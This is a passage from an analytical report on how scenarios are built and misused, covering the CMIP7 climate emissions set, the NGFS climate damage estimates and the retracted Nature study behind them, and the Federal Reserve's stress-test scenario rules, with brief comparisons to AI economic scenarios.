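Some cells of the matrix are empty because only SSP5 reached 8.5 watts per square metre without climate policy, and the models could not bring the divided world of SSP3 down to the lowest forcing levels. Few sets of assumptions therefore led to RCP8.5, which required both very fast economic growth and a return to coal.

Scenario sets for AI rarely separate their parts like this. A matrix that paired each level of capability with several speeds of adoption would show whether some pairs are impossible. Analysts now mostly settle that by judgement.

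Climate modellers labelled each scenario by its cell in the matrix, so the successor to RCP8.5 became SSP5-8.5. Readers took these labels to mean that each storyline leads to one level of warming. The scenario designers later called the naming "a failure in communication" in their replies to public review comments on *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. The 2026 names, such as High, Medium and Low, describe only the emissions path.

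### A thousand scenarios are not a sample

For its 2022 report, the IPCC collected scenarios from modelling teams around the world and estimated the warming in about 1,200 of them. *Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch et al., 2022) explains that the mix of scenarios depends on what teams happen to submit, so the median should not be treated as a best guess or the spread as the uncertainty. Teams submit scenarios they have run for other projects. Funders have paid for many studies of the Paris Agreement's goals, so the collection holds many scenarios with deep cuts in emissions. Some models account for hundreds of scenarios and others for a handful, and the collection leaves out any future that the models cannot solve.

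If one team submits 60 variants of a scenario and another submits three, the median mostly reflects the first team's work. Guivarch and colleagues advise analysts to check which models and projects dominate, and to select or weight the scenarios for the question at hand. Weighting helps with duplicates but not with a mistake that all the models share, such as the one Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had found in the assumption about coal. Both problems can also affect AI scenarios whose bounds rest on the range of published estimates.

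### The 2026 set

Van Vuuren and colleagues began work on the scenarios at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023, and sent drafts to an advisory group of about 80 people and then to the public. They required every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood. They set no numerical threshold and call plausibility a subjective judgement. The modelling teams released the final data on 1 September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran all seven through a simple climate model. The table gives the results, with ranges that cover 90 percent of the model's outcomes.

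| Scenario | What happens | Storyline | CO2 in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | SSP3 | 55 | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then deep cuts | SSP5 | −1 | 2.8°C (2.1 to 4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2 | 34 | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger policy from about 2040 | SSP2 | −9 | 2.3°C (1.7 to 3.3) |
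| Low | Warming probably stays below 2°C | SSP2 | −9 | 1.8°C (1.3 to 2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Passes 1.5°C, then removes CO2 on a huge scale | SSP2 | −25 | 1.7°C (1.2 to 2.5) |
| Very Low | As little warming as is still plausible | SSP1 | −6 | 1.6°C (1.1 to 2.5) |

Van Vuuren and colleagues judge the old top scenario implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. They designed its replacement to be "as high as plausible", assuming that voters turn against the energy transition, countries retreat into rivalry, and material shortages stop renewables from getting cheaper. Emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's in the new scenario, compared with roughly three times today's in SSP5-8.5.

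The modelling teams tried both SSP3 and SSP5 as the storyline for the High scenario. The two gave similar emissions, though SSP5's were often slightly higher. The designers chose SSP3 anyway because its divided world would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more useful for studying harm. They also wanted to avoid a flaw in the earlier SSP3 scenario, in which heavy air pollution reflected sunlight and masked some of the warming. The upper bound was therefore based on users' needs as well as on what modellers thought possible.

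Climate scientists kept the upper bound of their scenarios almost unchanged for two decades, then lowered it by more than a degree in one revision. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of the previous three generations through the same simple model and got 4.6, 4.9 and 4.6°C of warming by 2100, compared with 3.3°C for the new one. The lower end of the range rose by a smaller amount. The lowest scenario in the previous set had emissions falling steeply from 2020, which did not happen, so every scenario now passes 1.5°C at least for a time.

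The low end also depends on technology that barely exists. In Low-to-Negative, the world removes 2,360 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air by 2150, nearly sixty years of emissions at today's rate. Van Vuuren and colleagues kept removal within the range other researchers consider plausible, but no country has done anything on this scale. Critics of RCP8.5 have paid far less attention to this assumption than to RCP8.5's assumption about coal.

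Earlier scenario sets included futures without any climate policy, which served the same purpose as the no-AI path in AI studies. The new set has none, because so many countries now have climate policies that a world without them is no longer a useful starting point. The benchmark is now the Medium scenario, which freezes 2025 policies. Economists will face the same choice of benchmark once AI is so widespread that nobody can observe an economy without it.

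Two of the changes came from the public review. Massimo Tavoni, an economist who builds integrated assessment models, pointed to the growing political backlash against climate policy and asked for a scenario in which the world acts very late, so the designers added High-to-Low. Another commenter, Nathan Gillett, cited studies that put probabilities on future emissions and find middle-of-the-range paths more likely than extreme ones. David Huard, whose organisation advises planners on climate data, went further and quoted Schneider's argument from 25 years earlier that experts should give their best estimates.

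Van Vuuren replied that such probabilities are "conditional probabilities at best", because they take the current political situation for granted. The final paper cites the studies but assigns no probabilities, because the methods rest on judgements that the field does not widely share. It acknowledges that the highest and lowest scenarios are probably less likely than those in between, but warns readers not to take Medium as the most likely future.

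Users still face roughly the problem Schneider described. Anyone who treats the seven scenarios as equally likely will expect 2.3°C of warming by 2100 and a 43 percent chance of staying below 2°C, since three of the seven do. The set was not designed to produce either number. It includes three low-warming scenarios because researchers want to study the Paris goals, whereas current policies lead to 2.9°C.

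Even if we knew the exact probability of each scenario, the uncertainty about warming would remain large. The warming ranges for Medium and High mostly overlap, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to CO2 or how much of it forests and oceans will absorb. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary of the new set by the integrated assessment modellers' association (IAMC), notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. The new climate experiments should show more of this uncertainty, because most models will calculate how much CO2 stays in the air, whereas earlier rounds gave every model the same concentrations.

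### Whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible

The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, welcomes the retirement but rejects the reasons given for it. He argues that a scenario should be judged by the theory and evidence available when it was designed, and that RCP8.5 failed this test in 2011. It required about five times the world's proven coal reserves and a slowdown in the decades-long fall in solar panel prices. On this view, the world was never heading for RCP8.5, so climate policy did not avert it. Liebreich also objects to the phrase "no longer plausible", which he regards as cover for scientists who kept using the scenario too long.

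Chris Smith, one of the new set's designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but that changes in the world since then had made it implausible. Van Vuuren, who also led the work on the 2011 pathways, told them that it was always a low-probability, high-risk scenario. Pielke suggests that Van Vuuren is defending his own record. That may be true, but Pielke has been a prominent critic of the scenario for years and also has a record to defend.

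Pielke's strongest evidence is on solar costs, because the trend was visible at the time. His point about reserves is weaker. Proven reserves include only the coal that companies can extract profitably at current prices, and much more lies in the ground. The new High scenario also assumes burning considerably more fossil fuel than known reserves contain. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the scenario because estimates of total resources are larger still. Pielke takes it as a sign that the new set still assumes a return to coal. Anyone who rejects RCP8.5 because of reserves alone should also have doubts about High.

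Hausfather and colleagues try to measure how much of the change reflects real progress. They take the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 collection, about 3.5°C by 2100, as their guess at where the world had been heading. An early version of Medium gave 2.8°C, so they credit policy and cheaper technology with about 0.7°C. The rest of the gap of 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and Medium was never progress, because RCP8.5 was never the expected outcome. (With the final figure of 2.9°C for Medium, the credit would be 0.6°C.)

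This estimate is reasonable, but it uses the average of a scenario collection in the way Guivarch and colleagues warn against. If Pielke is right that the whole collection leans towards coal, 3.5°C is too high and the estimate overstates progress. Hausfather and colleagues point out an opposite bias, because many of the scenarios already include some of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011. Two outside estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement, by the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker, were also about 3.5°C. The most defensible conclusion is that the world has made real progress, but well under half as much as a comparison with RCP8.5 suggests.

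Schmidt, by contrast, regards the new set as a routine update and thinks high scenarios still have legitimate uses. Scientists studying a 4°C world need model runs that reach 4°C, and for the last IPCC report only SSP5-8.5 supplied enough of them. He also notes that ice-sheet models run with RCP8.5 still simulated less melting in Greenland than satellites and other instruments had observed. Because the ice models respond too weakly, a forcing that is too high could give a more realistic amount of melting. This is a fair reason to run the scenario as an experiment, but not to report its results as a forecast, because errors that cancel out for ice may not cancel out for crops or heatwaves.

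Both sides agree that people have misused the scenarios. Schmidt writes that consultants and banks have treated climate projections as predictions, and financial supervisors have built their own climate scenarios on the same kinds of model. He blames slow updating more than the choice of any one scenario. Replacing a pathway seems to take a decade, and he thinks the modellers could do it every year with proper funding. The designers finished the previous set in 2017 using data that ended in 2015, so several of its "future" years had passed by the time the IPCC reported in 2021, and AI scenarios go out of date much faster.

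### The political use of a retired scenario

American conservatives had attacked RCP8.5 well before its retirement. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 policy plan for the next Republican president, called on the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5". In May 2025 an executive order by President Trump listed the scenario as an example of misleading science in government. The order's passage on RCP8.5, which McSweeney and colleagues reproduce, is mostly accurate. It describes RCP8.5 as a worst case with doubtful assumptions about coal and reports scientists' warnings against presenting it as likely. Hausfather and Peters had made similar points in *Nature*.

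On 16 May 2026, Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, and it neither designed nor retired RCP8.5. The confusion is understandable because the IPCC published the scenarios of 2000 and encouraged the work that led to RCP8.5, but researchers in the CMIP project now design the scenario sets and the IPCC only assesses the results. Trump also treated a scenario as a forecast, though many of the papers that called RCP8.5 "business as usual" came close to doing the same.

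According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some on the right took the retirement of RCP8.5 to mean that global warming is no significant threat. *RCP8.5*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most climate regulation, argues that the scenario had misinformed numerous costly rules. It is legitimate to ask whether that is true of any rule whose benefits an agency calculated from RCP8.5 alone. The answer depends on how much of the benefit remains at 2.9 or 3.3°C, which the retirement does not show. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC has raised its estimate of the risks at any given level of warming, so the damage that older studies projected may still occur at lower emissions.

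They also point out that the Trump administration supports rolling back climate policy, restricts new clean energy and orders coal plants to stay open. Those are among the assumptions of the new High scenario.

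## Central banks' climate scenarios and a retracted damage estimate

Emissions scenarios project a level of warming, but banks need to know how that warming would affect incomes, property values and loan defaults. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, builds a set of scenarios to help estimate these effects. The group grew from eight members in 2017 to 152 by January 2026, according to its current strategy, *From Principles to Practice* (2026). Many central banks use the scenarios to test how banks and financial systems would cope with climate change, according to ESG Today's *NGFS Releases its First Short Term Climate Scenarios*.

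In November 2024 the NGFS replaced one formula in its scenarios, and the projected losses at least doubled in every one. Thirteen months later *Nature* retracted the study behind the formula.

### Two kinds of risk

The designers start from the ways in which a bank could lose money. Transition risk is the risk of losses from the move away from fossil fuels, as when a new carbon tax makes a coal plant worthless and its owner defaults on a loan. Physical risk is the risk of losses from the climate itself, whether from floods and storms or from steadily higher temperatures. Each risk can be low or high, which gives four families of scenarios. The NGFS (2024) describes seven scenarios in its presentation of the set:

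| Family | Transition risk | Physical risk | Scenario | Climate policy | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Low | Low | Low Demand | Strict at once, and people use less energy | 1.1°C |
| Orderly | Low | Low | Net Zero 2050 | Strict at once | 1.4°C |
| Orderly | Low | Low | Below 2°C | Gradually stricter | 1.8°C |
| Disorderly | High | Low | Delayed Transition | Nothing new until 2030, then very strict | 1.7°C |
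| Hot house world | Low | High | Nationally Determined Contributions | Governments keep all their pledges | 2.3°C |
| Hot house world | Low | High | Current Policies | Nothing new | 3.0°C |
| Too little, too late | High | High | Fragmented World | Late, and only in some countries | 2.4°C |

The NGFS gives no probabilities and says that the scenarios are "neither the most probable nor the most desirable" futures.

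Three integrated assessment models calculate the energy use and emissions in each scenario. A carbon price represents the overall strictness of climate policy, including taxes, subsidies and regulations. In Net Zero 2050, this price rises from $98 per tonne of CO2 in 2025 to $294 in 2035. A simple climate model converts the emissions into warming, a damage function converts the warming into lost output, and a macroeconomic model estimates unemployment, inflation, interest rates and share prices.

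Some economic assumptions depend on the scenario family. Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025), in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*, explain that governments in the orderly scenarios invest half of their carbon revenue and pay off debt with the rest, while in the others they cut taxes. In Delayed Transition and Fragmented World, investors also lose confidence in 2031 and 2032. These assumptions are reasonable, but they account for part of the finding that an early, coordinated transition is cheaper than a late one.

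### How a damage function works

A damage function is a formula that gives the share of output an economy loses at a given level of warming. The economist William Nordhaus, who first put such formulas into economic models, assumed that losses rise with the square of warming. His 2017 version gives a loss of about 8.5 percent at 6°C, according to three economists at the European Central Bank, Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska, in *Measuring economic losses caused by climate change*. That works out as

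Loss (percent of output) ≈ 0.24 × warming²

At 2°C the loss is 0.24 × 4, or about 1 percent. At 3°C it is 0.24 × 9, or about 2 percent.

The shape of the damage curve matters more than its starting point. A curve in which losses rise with the fourth power of warming can match Nordhaus's at 1.5°C, where the loss is about half a percent. At 3°C it gives a loss of 8.5 percent, four times Nordhaus's figure. Data from a world that has warmed by about 1.5°C can't show which curve is right.

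Economists also disagree about how long a rise in temperature keeps slowing growth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a permanent rise cuts output by 0.2 percent in its first year. If that is the whole effect, the economy stays 0.2 percent smaller than it would have been. If the same cut recurs for ten years and then stops, the loss reaches about 2 percent. If growth stays 0.2 percentage points lower for good, the loss after 50 years is 9.5 percent.

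A companion article, *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* by Aerts, Stracca and Trzcinska, applied a range of published damage functions to the warming in the Current Policies scenario. The loss by 2100 ranged from 2 to 45 percent of world output, with the same emissions and temperatures throughout.

### The switch to a higher estimate

The first NGFS release, in 2020, used three damage functions. From the second release on, the designers used only one, by Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz. They thought the results already contained enough uncertainty from the climate and from using several models. The Kalkuhl and Wenz function counted only changes in average temperature.

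The November 2024 release replaced it with one from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz had published in *Nature* that April. They compared economic growth with the weather in about 1,600 regions over four decades. Their formula also covers rainfall and swings in daily temperature, and it lets a climate shock reduce output for up to ten years. A short overview of the release by the NGFS (2024) gives these losses, measured against an imaginary world without climate change:

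| Loss of world output in 2050 | 2023 release | November 2024 release |
|---|---|---|
| Net Zero 2050 | 2% | 7% |
| Current Policies | 5% | 15% |

Only 1.5 of the 10 extra points in Current Policies come from a change in projected temperatures. The change of damage function was also larger than it appears from the table. The designers had used the 95th percentile of the old function's estimated damage because they thought the function left out too much, but they used the median for the new one.

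Aerts and colleagues chose the new function partly because they considered it better science, with more data and more kinds of climate effect. They also liked that its losses were near the top of the published range, since financial risk assessments should err on the side of caution. Caution is a good reason to use a high estimate as an upper bound, but a poor reason to use it in every scenario, including the mild ones. Readers could not tell whether the 15 percent was a best estimate or a bad case.

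The same presentation gives a loss of 30 percent by 2100 in Current Policies, relative to a world without climate change. In that world, the scenario's economy would grow by 215 percent, to 3.15 times its present size. A 30 percent loss would leave it at 2.2 times its present size, so it would still grow by about 120 percent. The NGFS gave the growth as more than 150 percent, apparently by taking the 30 percent off the growth instead of off the size of the economy.

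The new formula also came from colleagues of the people who used it. Kotz and Wenz work at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which helps to build the scenarios, and the NGFS thanks both in its presentation as members of the modelling team. Wenz had also co-written the old function. This is not evidence of bad faith, and few people know the subject better.

### Uzbekistan and the retraction

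In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. One group of critics had found errors in the economic data for Uzbekistan between 1995 and 1999. Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*, report that leaving out this one country reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62 percent to 23. (Those figures assume very high emissions, which is why they differ from the 30 percent in Current Policies.)

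One country can have this much influence because a standard statistical fit minimises squared errors, so a few extreme values can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. If a region's recorded output jumps or drops sharply because of bad record-keeping, and the weather there was unusual in the preceding years, the fit attributes some of the change to the weather. The formula then applies that false effect to the whole world.

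The second critique concerned the margin of error. Neighbouring regions share much of their weather and many of their economic shocks, so 1,600 regions are not 1,600 independent pieces of evidence. If regions moved together in groups of ten, there would be only 160 independent pieces, and the true margin of error would be about three times as wide as one calculated without the grouping.

The revised study corrected the Uzbek data, added controls for changes in data sources and for unusual trends, and allowed for links between neighbouring regions. Its central estimate of the loss by mid-century fell only from 19 to 17 percent, according to Particle.news' *Nature Retracts Influential Climate‑Economy Study Over Major Data, Method Flaws*. The uncertainty range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent, according to the retraction notice quoted by Legal Insurrection (2025). The chance that losses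 would differ between emissions scenarios by 2050 dropped from 99 to 90 percent. Because the revision made several changes at once, the small fall in the central estimate does not show how much the Uzbek data alone had mattered.

The authors accepted that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and the journal retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. By then other works had cited it 168 times, according to Retraction Watch. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research said in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that the authors would submit a new version for peer review.

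### What the NGFS told users

After the critiques appeared, the NGFS (2024) posted a notice on the release's web page that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This was roughly true of the central mid-century estimate, but not of the range around it. In November, the NGFS (2025) published a longer notice that left out the reassurance and listed the outputs that relied on the study.

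On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) asked users to take it into account when interpreting the results. It said that estimates of transition risk were almost entirely unaffected, as were the separate five-year short-term scenarios. It also promised a new method for the next release, due at the end of 2026, and advice from a new independent scientific committee. The committee is a sensible response, because the formula had been supplied from inside the project.

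The NGFS did not withdraw the loss figures. AEI's *A huge retraction the usual playbook and reason for optimism* argues that the only proper course for users was to ignore them, and that the NGFS should have corrected its damage function at once. The criticism is fair in one respect, because the NGFS left each bank to decide what to use instead. But there was no obvious replacement, because the 2023 figures came from a function the NGFS had dropped as too narrow, and the revised study had not passed peer review. Reducing the 15 percent loss for Current Policies in proportion to the fall in the study's central estimate would give about 13 percent, but that is a rough scaling and not an NGFS figure.

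Along with its November notice, the NGFS published guidance on its assumptions and a note on climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which changes such as the melting of an ice sheet become very hard to stop. It also added a variant of Current Policies in which the climate responds more strongly to emissions. In its July 2026 strategy, the NGFS promised to assess physical risk better in the next release and said it might introduce a new modelling framework in the one after. In late October 2026, the publications list on its website still did not include the new scenarios.

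### The complaint that losses were too small

Before the switch, the NGFS had faced the opposite criticism. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), a report by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, argued that the climate scenarios commonly used in finance made a hot house world look implausibly harmless, mainly because the models omit many of the dangers of severe warming, including tipping points. A pension fund that saw a loss of a few percent at 3°C might reasonably conclude that the risk was small.

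Carbon Tracker argued in *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* that even the higher losses of 2024 were too low, because the scenarios still assumed strong economic growth in a much hotter world. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of a later report, describes a proposal that the NGFS publish ranges of losses, such as 44 to 88 percent at 3°C. Those figures rest partly on expert judgement, because nobody has data from a world that hot.

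The retraction does not resolve the actuaries' objection. A damage function fitted to past weather cannot include events that have not yet happened, and Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the NGFS estimates omit sea-level rise and unprecedented extremes. The estimates also omit future adaptation, such as better cooling or new crops, which would reduce the losses. These omissions do not justify the retracted figure. If 15 percent turned out to be about right, that would be partly because a data error had offset the missing risks, and nobody could rely on that happening in other countries or decades.

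### One formula behind every scenario

In the 2023 release, 2050 losses were 2 percent under Net Zero 2050 and 5 percent under Current Policies. The new damage function raised them to 7 and 15 percent, and both increases were larger than the original three-point gap between the scenarios. The loss under Net Zero 2050 is now larger than the loss under Current Policies was in the old release. If a bank had taken 2 to 5 percent as the range of possible losses, both new estimates would have been above that range a year later, though its scenarios had hardly changed.

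The NGFS showed a wide uncertainty band around the new function's projected losses. But the band was calculated on the assumption that the data and method were sound, so it did not reflect the problem with Uzbekistan's data. The second critique suggests that the band was too narrow even for the uncertainty it was meant to cover.

In both releases, the loss under Current Policies is at least twice the loss under Net Zero 2050, so the ranking of the two scenarios did not change. The estimated benefit of following Net Zero 2050 instead of Current Policies changed much more, rising from 3 to 8 percent of output. In the growth path that all seven scenarios share, the world economy reaches $281 trillion in 2050, so the benefit rose from about $8 trillion to about $22 trillion a year. The NGFS itself warns against using the scenarios alone to weigh the costs and benefits of climate action.

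The scenarios all share one growth path, so the spread between them can't show how much the results depend on it. The same is true of the supply of capital in the Anthropic Institute's set.

Supervisors have good reason to prescribe a single damage function. If banks could choose their own, many would choose a mild one, and their results could not be compared. The NGFS could prevent this and still show the uncertainty by prescribing two functions. Running all seven scenarios with both would double the work for users, but the functions disagree most at high temperatures, so a second run of Current Policies alone would capture most of the difference.

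## Bank stress tests and the Bank of England's AI scenarios

Banks that use the NGFS climate scenarios can decide how far to trust them, but large American banks have no such choice about the severely adverse scenario, a hypothetical deep recession. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests them against it and uses the results to set how much capital each bank must have. Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything, rather than the machines and buildings that economists call capital.

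Because so much money depends on this one scenario, the Fed has to defend it in public and has written rules for choosing it. The rules are much more specific than the reasons that Acemoglu, Korinek or the OECD give for their bounds. But they depend on a long record of past recessions, and no comparable record exists for AI.

### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

The test starts from what each bank owns and owes on a fixed date. The Fed then estimates, quarter by quarter, what the bank would earn and lose if the scenario happened. Higher unemployment means more unpaid mortgages and credit cards, and lower house prices mean the bank recovers less from each mortgage default. The Fed uses these estimates to calculate the bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

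The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how a bank's stress test result determines its "stress capital buffer", the capital it needs on top of the legal minimum. The buffer equals the fall from the bank's starting capital ratio to its lowest ratio in the scenario, plus a year of planned dividends.

In an invented example, a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio starts at 13 percent and falls to 10 percent at the worst point, and its planned dividends equal 0.5 percent of those assets. Its buffer is the fall plus the dividends, which is 3.5 percent, or $35 billion. If a milder scenario lowered the ratio only to 10.5 percent, the buffer would be $30 billion, and the bank could pay the other $5 billion to its shareholders. The bank therefore has good reason to argue over each percentage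 point of unemployment in the scenario.

The Fed has its own reasons to resist. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, investors lost confidence in banks whose capital ratios were still above the legal minimum, because the ratios reflected past losses and investors were worried about future ones. The stress test is meant to account for possible future losses.

### The rule for unemployment

In its stress test scenarios, the Federal Reserve chooses a path for unemployment first and fits most of the other variables to it, because it regards unemployment as the best single indicator of a bad economy. Under its *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019), unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, typically by about 4. If that leaves the rate below 10 percent, the Fed usually sets the peak at 10 percent.

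The range of 3 to 5 points comes from the recessions since the Second World War that the Fed classes as severe:

| Recession | Fall in GDP | Total rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 3.6% | 3.2 |
| 1973–75 | 3.1% | 4.1 |
| 1981–82 | 2.8% | 3.3 |
| 2007–09 | 4.3% | 5.1 |
| Average | 3.5% | 3.9 |

The 10 percent floor is roughly the average peak unemployment rate for the last three of these recessions. According to the Fed's figures, unemployment was about 8, 11 and 9 percent when they ended. It rose another 0.7 points after the first and 0.6 points after the third, which brings the average peak to about 9.8 percent.

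In its 2025 proposal, the Fed counts four recessions as severe, including the pandemic recession of 2020, but leaves that one out when it derives the range. The range is therefore based on only three recessions, and it depends on the Fed's judgment about which ones to include.

The rule has two parts to limit procyclicality, the tendency of some rules to make booms and busts worse. Banks lend freely in good years, when few borrowers default, and the risks they take are hard to see until the economy turns. If the test were mild in good years and harsh in bad ones, banks would need little capital while they took those risks and would have to find more during a slump, perhaps by cutting lending. The table compares the Fed's rule with two simpler ones.

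| Unemployment when the test starts | Peak if it always rises 4 points | Peak if it always rises to 10% | Peak under the Fed's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 4.5% | 8.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 6% | 10% | 10% | 10 to 11% |
| 8% | 12% | 10% | 11 to 13% |
| 10% | 14% | 10% | 13 to 15% |

A stress test that always raises unemployment by 4 points is mild at the top of a boom. A fixed peak of 10 percent solves that problem but produces no recession when unemployment is already 10 percent, so the Fed considered and rejected it. The Fed's rule keeps the test stressful at both ends of the economic cycle. The Fed expects to choose a rise of less than 4 points when unemployment is high but the job market is improving and banks have already taken their losses. Its stated aim is only to avoid making the cycle worse, not to counteract a boom.

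Each part of the rule is consistent with history, but together they can produce a scenario that has not happened. Whenever unemployment starts below 5 percent, the floor forces a rise of more than 5 points, which is about the largest in the table. The 2019 document says that even the top of the range is consistent with severe postwar recessions. That is true, but the floor can override the range, as it did in 2026.

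### Publishing the recipe

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models that estimate banks' losses in its stress test, invite comments on the scenario each year before making it final, and write rules for many more variables, including share prices, market volatility, corporate bonds and commercial property. It wanted to make the test more transparent and banks' capital requirements less volatile.

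Under the proposed rules, anyone can work out parts of the scenario in advance. Share prices, for example, fall by 50 percent plus half of their gain over the previous twelve months, with the extra fall capped at 10 percentage points. Shares rose by about 16 percent in 2025, so in the 2026 scenario they fall by 58 percent. Unemployment rises quickly at first and then more slowly. For a total rise of 5.5 points over seven quarters, the formula gives an increase of about 1.5 points in the first quarter and 0.1 in the last.

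The formula for share prices is also countercyclical, because the crash is bigger after a boom. The Fed's draft 2026 scenario had a fall of 54 percent. The final version raised it to 58 percent because new data showed that share prices had gained more over the year than the Fed had estimated.

A predictable stress test can be flawed because banks can prepare for it. In the consultation before the 2019 rules, one respondent argued that a bank that knows the scenario in advance can rearrange its business to do well on the test without becoming safer. The 2019 document gives a similar reason for varying the sudden market shock applied to banks with large trading operations. For the 2026 test, the Fed published its draft in October 2025 and measured the banks as they stood on 31 December, so they had about two months to adjust. Against this, banks can plan better and lend more if they understand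 how much capital each kind of business will require. That seems a fair reason to publish the models, but a weaker one to publish the scenario before the measuring date.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) reports only five comments on the draft scenario. One called the scenario overly severe and implausible, and said that its variables would not behave that way together. The same comment objected that share prices would fall over three quarters more than twice as fast as they ever had.

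The Fed replied that recessions differ, that a test should look forward, and that share prices had fallen by 46 percent in the recessions of 1973 and 2001 and by 48 percent in 2007 to 2009. Its defence of the speed of the fall is less convincing. In the scenario, 84 percent of the fall comes in the first two quarters, whereas in past crashes an average of 63 percent came in the two quarters before the bottom. The only precedent the Fed gives for such an abrupt fall is 1962. Another respondent suggested that market volatility should fade quickly after its peak, as it usually does. The Fed accepted that this might fit the historical data well but kept a slow, straight-line decline, partly to match the scenario's long recession. Someone else could not reproduce the published figures for GDP and inflation from the Fed's description of its model, which suggests that publishing a model does not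 always let outsiders check it.

The Fed made small concessions, such as softer shocks to some commodities and mortgage securities, but left the unemployment path unchanged. The final version, in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), applies to 32 banks. In it, investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk. US unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027, house prices fall 30 percent and commercial property prices fall 39 percent. The economies of the euro area, Britain and Japan, among others, also suffer. The 5.5-point rise in unemployment is larger than any in the table of severe recessions.

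Unlike most of the AI scenario sets, this one has only two members, the severely adverse scenario and a baseline that follows the average of private forecasts. Neither has an assigned probability.

### Measuring "severe but plausible"

Supervisors often say that a stress scenario should be severe but plausible, and the two requirements conflict. The Fed supports the plausibility of its scenario mostly by citing precedents for each variable separately. But a combination of values can be odd even if each value has occurred before, and this was part of the complaint about the 2026 scenario.

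In 2009 Thomas Breuer and colleagues proposed judging the combination by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the scenario lies from the historical average, in units that allow for how variables normally move together.

Two variables are enough to show how it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly change in unemployment averages zero and has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical variation) of 1 point. GDP growth averages 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between them is −0.8, which means that unemployment usually rises when growth is poor. Let u and g be the number of standard deviations by which unemployment and growth differ from their averages. Then

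Distance² = (u² + 1.6 × u × g + g²) ÷ 0.36

Both constants come from the correlation: 1.6 is twice 0.8, and 0.36 is 1 minus 0.8 squared.

| Scenario | u | g | Distance if the variables were unrelated | Distance allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment up 3 points, GDP down 4% | 3 | −3 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Unemployment up 3 points, GDP up 8% | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 9.5 |

Each variable on its own is equally extreme in both scenarios. The recession is less unusual once correlation is taken into account, because falling output and rising unemployment normally occur together. The boom with mass layoffs becomes much more unusual. If the variables followed a bell curve, a year at least as unusual as the recession would occur about once in 150 years, and a year at least as unusual as the boom would essentially never occur.

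A supervisor can set a limit on the distance from the average, and a computer then searches within that limit for the combination that would cause a given bank the largest loss. This improves on arguing about whether a story sounds believable, because the same limit applies to every combination.

Setting the limit still requires judgement. The limit also has to grow with the number of variables, because the average squared distance equals that number. The Fed's scenario has 28 variables, so an ordinary year would be about 5 units from the average, further than the recession in the example.

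The Fed considered a related method, which was to pick a scenario with a chosen probability, such as 5 or 1 percent, from a large economic model's forecast. It chose to base its scenarios on past recessions instead. It thought that people find "a deep recession" easier to understand than "a 1 percent outcome", that choosing the percentage would be difficult, and that the estimate of uncertainty would depend on the model. It also wanted to ensure that the scenario included a recession, which choosing a probability does not guarantee. These reasons are sensible, though the first is about communication, not whether the scenario is plausible.

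The more serious trouble with any measure of this kind is that it treats the past as a guide to what can happen. House prices are a good example, because they caught out a lot of people. The Fed identifies three American housing recessions since 1980:

| Housing recession | Change in house prices | Change relative to income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–85 | +27% | −16% |
| 1989–97 | +11% | −17% |
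| 2005–12 | −30% | −41% |

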